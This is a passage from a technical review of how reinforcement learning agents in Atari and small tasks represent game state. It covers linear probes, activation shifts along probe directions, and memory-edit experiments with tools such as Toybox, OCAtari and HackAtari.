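The result shows that an expert Pong agent doesn't need a full description of the game state. It is much weaker evidence that reward training normally discards the information an agent doesn't need. Ordinary PPO agents with trainable filters used 58 to 64 of the 64 units. In three longer runs with frozen filters, the number of active units settled within 15 to 30 million steps, but the average score didn't turn positive until 35 to 105 million steps later. The other units became inactive before the agents could play well, so the agents can't have dropped them after learning what mattered. Norton later found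 that subtracting the average screen kept nearly all the units active, which also suggests that the training process, rather than Pong itself, made units inactive.

### Signs that more survives

Seaquest's diver clusters are evidence that the layer keeps more than the highest Q-value, because having a diver on board didn't raise that value. But divers probably did change the Q-values of individual actions, so the layer may still keep only what it needs to compute them.

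Dumas, Laurito and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they looked for value in PPO agents playing Pong against each other. They trained a linear probe f without labels, using the two players' views s and s′ of the same moment. One player's gain is the other's loss, so they minimized

$$(f(s)+f(s'))^2+\alpha\big[(1-|f(s)|)^2+(1-|f(s')|)^2\big]$$

where α sets the weight of the second part, which stops the probe from always answering 0. In several layers, the probe found which side the ball was on, or which side it was approaching, instead of value. Either answer can satisfy the formula perfectly, with +1 for one player and −1 for the other. The agent's value estimate fits it less well, because it stayed near even until the ball had passed a player.

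Probes trained on the value estimates detected value in the network that chooses actions. These layers therefore represent the ball's side or direction as well as value, but side and direction also help to predict return. Dumas and colleagues call the work an initial exploration and did not measure the probes' accuracy.

### Reusing Rainbow's features

Transfer experiments test whether features learned for one task help with another task that has different returns. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* trained Rainbow for 200 million frames on the default modes of Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout. It then froze the features and trained new value estimates on other modes of the same game for 10 million frames. Freeway's other modes, for example, have heavier traffic, different speeds and trucks.

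Over 15 runs, agents with Rainbow's features generally did better than agents that learned everything from scratch. Agents with fixed random features generally failed to learn. These results are good evidence that value-based training makes useful information easier to learn from, but not that it preserves irrelevant variables. The positions of vehicles matter in every mode of Freeway, so features containing only return-relevant variables would also transfer. The random features may also have contained the necessary information, since Norton's agents learned to play Pong at an expert level from random filters when they had far more time.

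The same study trained DQNs to reach one goal in a maze and then reused their frozen features for other goals. With the usual rectifier units, the features helped mainly when the new goal was similar to the old one. This would happen if the network merged positions with the same Q-values, because two positions can have the same Q-values for one goal but different ones for another. None of the features transferred successfully with a linear output layer, but some did with a nonlinear one, so features can contain useful information about a new task that a linear readout can't use.

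Mixed results come from Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, who moved layers between Rainbow agents for Berzerk, Krull and River Raid. In one set of trials they copied four of the five layers, froze them and retrained only the output layer. These were the results when the copied layers came from an agent trained on the same game:

| Game | Result compared with training from scratch |
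|---|---|
| Berzerk | no benefit |
| Krull | faster learning and a higher final score |
| River Raid | no useful policy |

In River Raid, the new agent failed even though the features contained what it needed. The original agent had played well using a linear output layer on exactly those features, but the new agent's training didn't find suitable weights. Probes are easier to train because they learn from correct labels, but they can fail for the same reason, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the features lack a variable. The differences between the games are also uncertain because there were only three runs per setting.

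### Probes for reward and expert action

Another way to judge features is to probe them for quantities tied directly to the task. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* uses two such probes on nine Atari games. Its reward probe predicts whether a reward occurs in a given state, and its action probe predicts which action a fully trained DQN would take there. Both are linear and need no RAM labels, and the evaluation takes up to 600 times less computation than training agents on the features.

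The link between reward-probe scores and agent performance also held across all nine games (p < 0.001). The paper argues that predicting immediate reward is like predicting the return with a very small discount factor, so reward-probe scores roughly indicate how well features support value estimates.

The encoder with the better reward score didn't always have the better action score. One encoder had F1 scores of 64.9 for reward and 22.7 for the expert's action, while another had 62.2 and 26.8. These encoders learned mainly by predicting their own future features, so the scores don't show what a DQN keeps. The same probes would still be useful on a DQN, because high scores for reward and action with a low score for the number of lives would suggest that the network had selectively lost information about lives.

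### Reward without state, and state without reward

Allchin measured his agents' reward and their knowledge of the state separately in his study of hidden automata. The agents were mostly recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. He trained them with PPO or A2C rather than Q-learning, and he did not use Atari games.

Each task is an automaton with a few states, and each symbol it receives moves it to its next state. In the main experiments, the agent chooses about half the symbols and the rest are random. The agent sees the symbols but never the state, and it earns 1 point if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. In the parity task, for example, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent earns the point if the number is even at the end. Because the rules are known, Allchin could calculate the best achievable reward and probe the network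 for the true state.

One agent represented the state but still played badly. Its task was to finish with the symbols 1000, and the probe beat guessing by 62 percentage points, but the agent earned only 41% of the best achievable reward. Few agents played well when the probe did poorly. Allchin tested 153 randomly generated automata, and in 106 of them the probe recovered less than half of what guessing missed. Only two of those 106 agents earned at least 85% of the best achievable reward.

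The agents might have ignored only distinctions that made no difference to reward. To check, Allchin merged states that had the same best achievable reward and the same best actions for every number of remaining steps, then scored the probes again. None of the 106 failures disappeared. The agent may not have needed some of the remaining distinctions at a given moment, but irrelevance probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

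Task structure was a better predictor. In some automata, no symbol leads two different states to the same next state, so the agent must keep track of the state from the first symbol to the last. Agents failed the probe on 86 of 103 such automata, but on only 20 of the other 50. Networks trained directly on the state labels could represent the states, so the agents had enough capacity to represent them but didn't learn to.

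This is a strong argument against assuming that every variable missing from an agent's representation was irrelevant to return. It applies less directly to a DQN playing Breakout. Allchin's agents had to learn to build up the state from memory, but in Breakout the ball and bricks are on the screen and even random filters preserve much of their layout, so a DQN mostly has to avoid losing information that is already in its input.

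### Other explanations for a low score

To rule out a faulty probe, researchers can test whether it recovers the agent's own Q-values. A DQN's output layer is linear, so a linear regression on the final hidden layer should predict them almost perfectly. If it doesn't, the probe's training is at fault, perhaps because the activations are very small, and its low scores for other variables are weak evidence that the layer doesn't encode them.

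The next possibility is that the network encodes the variable nonlinearly, since the output layer guarantees only that the Q-values are linearly decodable. In Allchin's study, a small nonlinear probe reversed only 3 of the 106 failures, so nonlinear coding explained few of them. The proportion could be quite different in a DQN.

A network can lose information for reasons unrelated to return if some of its units are inactive, meaning they output zero for every screen. A probe gets no information from these units, and the loss may affect relevant and irrelevant variables alike. Researchers should report how many units are active and repeat the random-network baseline with the same number of randomly chosen active units. If the trained network then scores about the same as the baseline on both groups of variables, its low scores probably come from having fewer active units.

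An agent's experience may also be too narrow for it to discover that a variable matters. In Freeway, a player who always presses up gets about 65% of the best score without looking at the traffic. One of Norton's PPO agents scored 21.1 this way with no active units in either trained layer, while the best agents scored about 33.5. Car positions matter for good play, but this agent had settled on a strategy that ignored them. Similarly, the Seaquest DQN never collected more than two divers, so it never received the bonus for bringing up six. A variable's relevance to return therefore has to be measured twice, once with the agent continuing the game and once with a stronger player continuing it. If the variable matters only when the stronger player continues, the agent never learned its importance.

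Narrow play also limits the probe's data. When Allchin probed his agents on random play instead of their own, 102 of the 106 failures remained and 10 new ones appeared. The agents' own play had covered at least 93% of the states on average, far more than an Atari agent sees of its game.

Training with too little reward can fail to teach a network to represent anything, as with the PPO agent that never scored in Montezuma's Revenge. Its low probe score doesn't show what an agent would discard after learning to play. In Allchin's parity task, when reward came only at the end, the probe beat guessing by 20 percentage points with the best of four training methods. When Allchin added rewards for moves that improved the chance of success, the lead rose to 30 points, about the same as for agents that also trained to predict the state directly. The hidden state was equally relevant in both cases,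 but the agents learned more of it when the reward came sooner.

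## Testing whether the network uses a decoded variable

To test whether a DQN uses a variable that a probe can decode, an experimenter changes the variable in the network's activations or in the game and sees how the Q-values change.

### Why a probe can succeed on an unused variable

A probe may succeed because the variable correlates with something else. Pong's built-in opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle predicts the height of the ball well. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that a PPO agent for Pong kept strong connections to the opponent's position for this reason. When the researchers removed that position from the input and retrained the agent, it played only slightly worse. In an agent that relies on the opponent's position, a probe for the ball's position could score well even if the network made little use of it.

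A hidden layer can also carry a variable over from the pixels without the variable affecting the output. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, a probe on the raw pixels of Breakout reached an R² of 0.9989 for the paddle's position and 0.9998 for the score. A similar R² from a hidden layer may only mean that the layer preserved part of the image. The final hidden layer of a DQN has hundreds of directions that don't affect any Q-value, and the variable may lie in one of them.

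### Shifting activations along the probe's direction

Suppose a linear probe predicts the ball's height from the activations h of the final hidden layer as v·h + c. The experimenter moves the activations along the probe's weights v and recomputes the Q-values:

$$h'=h+\alpha\frac{v}{\|v\|},\qquad Q'=Wh'+b$$

The shift has length α and raises the probe's prediction by α‖v‖. If the probe's weights v are (6, 8, 0), then ‖v‖ = 10, and a shift with α = 1 simulates a ball 10 pixels higher on the screen.

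For example, consider those weights in a layer of three units with activations h = (1, 1, 2). The Q-value of "up" is 0.5h₁ + 0.1h₃ − 0.5, and that of "down" is −0.5h₁ + 0.2h₃ + 0.5. A second probe can decode the number of lives from the second unit alone.

| Shift of length 1 | New activations | Q-value of "up" | Q-value of "down" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 1, 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | down |
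| along the ball probe (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.6, 1.8, 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | up |
| along a random direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1, 1.6, 2.8 | 0.28 | 0.56 | down |
| along the lives probe (0, 1, 0) | 1, 2, 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | down |

Raising the ball makes "up" the better action, as the rules of Pong suggest, while the random shift doesn't change the choice. The number of lives can be decoded perfectly in this example, but no Q-value depends on it.

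Because the output layer is linear, the shift changes the Q-value of action a by α(w_a·v)/‖v‖ on every screen, where w_a is the action's list of output weights. The test therefore takes very little compute, but it can't detect effects that depend on the situation. For example, oxygen in Seaquest should matter most when it is nearly gone. To detect this, the experimenter has to shift an earlier layer and run the rest of the network, where the rectifiers can make the effect vary from screen to screen.

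A random direction is a weak control. In a layer of 512 units, a random shift typically changes a Q-value by only 1/√512, or about 4%, of the largest change that a shift of the same length could cause. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer than 512 directions, so shifting along a probe's direction may have a larger effect simply because the probe's direction is one of these. A stronger control is to shift by the difference between the activations for two unrelated screens, scaled to the same length.

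The shifted activations should also stay within the range that real screens produce. A large shift can make some of them negative, which never happens after a rectifier. Even a small shift can be unrealistic, because the best direction for decoding the ball's height isn't always the direction in which the activations move when the ball rises. The test is therefore worth repeating with a shift along the average difference between the activations for high and low balls.

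### Activation shifts in other networks

The test comes from work on Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) changed the network's activations until a probe decoded a board with one square altered, and found that the predicted moves fitted the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) obtained the same kind of result by simply adding a probe's vector at each layer.

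A shift of fixed size can be too weak to affect an agent. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, which studies a box-pushing agent, instead chose the size of each shift so that the probe's output reached a target value. On levels of standard difficulty, the shifts affected the agent only when their size was chosen this way.

In his hidden-automaton study, Allchin compared shifts along the probe's direction with random shifts of the same length. On one task, shifts along the probe's direction produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases across five training runs, while random shifts produced it in 4% to 7%. In two of the five runs, shifts along the probe's direction did no better than random ones, although the state was decodable on this task.

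Nobody appears to have run this test on a DQN playing Atari games. The nearest experiment is in *Prism* (2026), which includes a DQN among its agents but does not use Atari games. *Prism* assigns each state to one of a set of discrete concepts. Replacing the assigned concept with another changed the action in 69.4% of 2,500 trials, so the concepts affect what the agent does. But each concept categorizes a whole situation, so the result doesn't show whether the agent uses any particular state variable.

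The missing experiment needs only the probe's weights and the output weights, so it would take little extra work for anyone who has already probed a DQN's final hidden layer.

### The world models IRIS and DIAMOND

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* is the closest Atari study, and it shifts the activations of a world model. It covers two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, both trained to predict the next frame of a game. IRIS divides each frame into a 4 × 4 grid, encodes each square as one of 512 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a ten-layer transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by starting from noise and gradually removing it.

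These are the R² values for Breakout, taken from the best layer of each model:

| Source of the features | Ball x | Ball y | Paddle x | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
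| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Nonlinear probes add at most 0.06 for IRIS and 0.10 for DIAMOND. In Pong, linear probes do even better on the ball, reaching 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND, and nonlinear probes add at most 0.03.

Linear probe scores for the ball's x position vary much more across layers in DIAMOND than in IRIS. In IRIS, R² is 0.83 in the picture encoder and about 0.84 to 0.85 in the transformer's layers. In DIAMOND, it rises from as low as −1.45 in the early layers to 0.81 at the narrowest point of the network. In one later layer it is −0.27, but a nonlinear probe reaches 0.91, so a linear probe of that layer alone would wrongly suggest that the model no longer represented the ball's position.

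The paddle and score results are weak evidence of learning, since probes on raw pixels do just as well. The ball results are more interesting, but the random baseline is suspiciously poor. It scores −1.14 even for the paddle, which a linear probe can decode almost perfectly from the pixels, whereas Norton's random encoders preserved the positions of the ball and paddles in Pong well. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of IRIS's 0.85 comes from training.

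For the activation test, the study shifted the layer 5 activations of IRIS on Breakout, using the formula above. It measured the effect by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions for the next token stay the same and grows as they change. The divergence correlated with the size of the shift at 0.97 for each ball coordinate and for the paddle. At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. If two tokens were equally likely before the shift, these values would correspond to raising the probability of one from 50% to about 63% for the paddle and 53% for the ball.

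The paper concludes that the model uses these representations. The evidence is weak because the paper doesn't include a comparison with random directions, and a larger push in almost any direction that affects the output should change the predictions more. KL divergence also doesn't show whether the predictions changed in the right way. A better test would decode the predicted tokens into a picture and check whether the ball moved in the intended direction by roughly the intended distance.

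The researchers also replaced whole tokens. Replacing the one that covers part of the score and bricks produced a divergence above 1.0 and changed about half of the predicted tokens. Three kinds of replacement gave similar rankings of the tokens by importance. This is stronger evidence that the model uses that part of the screen, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the score, the bricks or both.

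IRIS and DIAMOND show how much of the game state is linearly decodable when a model is trained to predict images. A world model has to predict where the ball will appear and which digits the score will show, so losing either one directly increases its training loss. A DQN could keep much less of the state without increasing its own loss, so none of these results is evidence about value networks.

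### Changing a variable in the emulator's memory

An experimenter can also change the game instead of the network. The experimenter makes the same edit as in the test for return-relevance, lets the emulator draw the new screen, and compares the agent's Q-values before and after the edit, rather than playing on to compare returns. If the ball in Pong moves from just above the paddle's reach to just below it, the Q-value of "down" should rise above that of "up". The Q-values should stay almost the same if only the printed score changes.

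*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the game state in small environments outside Atari and observes how the agent's action changes. In one, an agent steers a spacecraft towards a landing pad. Moving the craft from the right of the pad to the left changed the value of one unit from 4.00 to −4.48, and the agent switched from its left engine to its main engine. In a card game, reducing the player's hand from 20 to 14 changed the action from "stick" to "hit".

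Editing the game state takes more care in Atari games because a DQN receives four frames at once. If the experimenter moves the ball only in the latest frame, it appears to have jumped across the screen at an impossible speed. The experimenter can edit the earlier frames to match, or let the game run until all four come from the edited state, although other objects will also have moved by then.

Changing the labelled byte doesn't always change the game either. *OCAtari* (2023), whose software can read and write the console's memory, notes that games store some values they never use to compute the next state. An object's position on the screen can also depend on several bytes, as in Kangaroo. Experimenters therefore need to check the new screen before interpreting the agent's response.

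Probing the network before and after the edit makes the result more informative:

| Probe's prediction | Q-values | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| follows the edit | change | the layer represents the variable and may use it |
| follows the edit | stay the same | the variable is decodable but unused in this situation |
| does not follow | change | the probe relied on a correlated variable, or the layer encodes the edit in another form |
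| does not follow | stay the same | the layer has lost the variable, or the edit is not visible |

The memory edit in the first row doesn't quite prove that the network uses the information the probe found, because it changes all the activations that depend on the picture. An activation shift tests a direction in the layer more specifically, but is less realistic. Using both methods would cover most of the weaknesses of either one.

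### Edits that produce impossible states

Some edits break the rules of the game, such as placing the ball inside a brick. Others produce a legal position that normal play could never reach. The network was not trained on either kind, so a strange Q-value may be due to the unfamiliar image more than to a failure to represent the edited variable.

An edit can also change more than the experimenter intended. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call this a "fat-hand" intervention and give the example of moving the player, which also changes its distance from every enemy. The experimenter then can't attribute the agent's response to position alone.

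The game can make an edit useless even when the new state is legal. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) launched the ball in Breakout at 72 different angles. A perfectly horizontal ball bounced between the side walls forever without reaching a brick or the paddle, so the agent would score zero whatever it did. In Amidar, a maze game, the enemies seem to follow a fixed timetable. If an experimenter moves one, it jumps back to its scheduled position at the next step.

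An experimenter can reduce these problems by collecting states from human play, from another agent or after a few random moves, and choosing pairs that differ mainly in one variable. Such pairs are harder to obtain than edited states, but all of them are possible in the game.

### A value-based agent on edited Amidar boards

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested a value-based agent, a DQN with three improvements that Rainbow also uses, on edited games of Amidar. The player earns points by walking along each segment of a grid for the first time while avoiding five enemies. The researchers built their own copy of the game so that they could change one part of its state before play began.

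They made five kinds of change:

- removing one to four enemies
- moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path
- adding a segment to the grid
- marking one to four segments as already walked
- starting the player in a random place

In one example, marking a single segment as already walked cut the agent's reward to about a tenth. This change put the player closer to finishing the level, so a good policy should have lost very little. When segments were filled or the player started in a new place, the agent often stood still and died without completing any segment.

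These situations were playable, since agents trained on them from the start earned 77% of the usual reward with filled segments and 90% with random starting places. The same check fails for removed enemies. The agent trained with enemies removed earned only 14%, although fewer enemies should make the game easier, so something probably went wrong in its training.

The original agent consistently overestimated its future reward in edited states, whereas its errors in normal play were small and centred on zero. The overestimates were largest where it earned least. This is partly because the error is defined as the predicted value minus the reward the agent actually obtains, so if the prediction stays the same and the agent plays badly, the error grows.

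Distances in the last hidden layer are more useful for judging what the network represents. Witty and colleagues found that activations were furthest from those seen in training in the conditions where the agent did worst, including filled segments and new starting places. The layer's activations therefore distinguished these states from familiar ones, but the agent's Q-values didn't lead to sensible actions. However, a large distance doesn't show that a probe could decode which segment the experimenter had filled.

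An agent that began each training game with 50 random actions scored almost twice as much as the original on the edited boards. Some of the failure therefore came from narrow training, and value-based learning doesn't inevitably produce the original agent's response to a filled segment.

### Toybox tests of tunnels, enemies and shields

Toybox reimplements Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that an experimenter can pause the game, change any part of its state and resume. Tosch and colleagues used it to test agents trained with PPO and A2C, neither of which is a value-based method.

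A PPO agent for Breakout handled most of the 72 launch angles, including many it had probably never met. The researchers then tested whether it aims at tunnels. For each brick, they removed the others in its column, so that hitting the remaining brick would complete a tunnel. An agent that aims at tunnels should hit that brick quickly wherever it is. This agent quickly cleared a column near the centre and was somewhat faster in a few places to the left, but took about equally long for the rest. It tended to send the ball to the same places however the bricks were arranged.

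The result is consistent with the DQN map, which separated Breakout states by their tunnels, because a network can assign a higher value to an open tunnel without being able to steer the ball into a nearly finished one. For the same reason, a cluster of tunnel states is poor evidence that the agent tunnels deliberately.

In Amidar, an A2C agent did well when enemies followed the same movement schedule as in training. When enemies started close to the player, it used the jump button to get past them. Without jumps, it died quickly whenever enemies didn't follow the training schedule. Tosch and colleagues suggest that the agents had memorized enemy paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies. In Space Invaders, removing some or all of the shields didn't noticeably change where the player spent its time.

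### Agents that use irrelevant variables

The printed score in Amidar doesn't affect which points are still available. Atrey and colleagues nevertheless found that it affected an A2C agent's play. They edited the score in four ways and followed 50 runs of each for 1,000 steps:

| Edit | New score |
|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Random | a number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps |
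| Fixed | one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game |
| Decreasing | starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at each step |

All four edits changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier. The researchers single out the resets and random scores, in which the number jumped around, as harmful to performance. These edits probably hurt because Amidar is deterministic and the agent follows similar routes in every game, so it can use the score to track its progress along the route.

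This complicates the test for return-relevance. If an experimenter changes the score and lets this agent keep playing, its return changes, but only because the agent reacts to the digits. Replaying the same sequence of actions with the original and changed scores would show that the score doesn't affect the available reward.

Saliency maps did not reveal the effect of the edits. The score looked about equally important in all conditions, and changes in its saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.041 to 0.274). Atrey and colleagues also reviewed 46 claims that other researchers had based on saliency maps and found further experimental evidence for only three. One of the other 43 was that the Seaquest DQN mistakes a diver for an enemy. A more direct test of this claim would be to edit the diver in the game and compare the Q-values of shooting it and approaching it.

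In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) trained A2C agents on a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no points. They then created 100 situations in which both balls reached the agent's side at once, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Across 50 agents, the trained networks still placed some attention on the unrewarded ball, and the agents sometimes played it.

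*HackAtari* (2024) applies this kind of experiment to the original Atari games by changing their memory during play or at the start of an episode. Its variants include new colours in Freeway and altered gameplay in Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man. In Pong, trained agents play worse when an experimenter hides the opponent or changes how it moves, even if the ball stays visible. A probe for the ball could miss this dependence in ordinary games, where the opponent and the ball nearly always move together.
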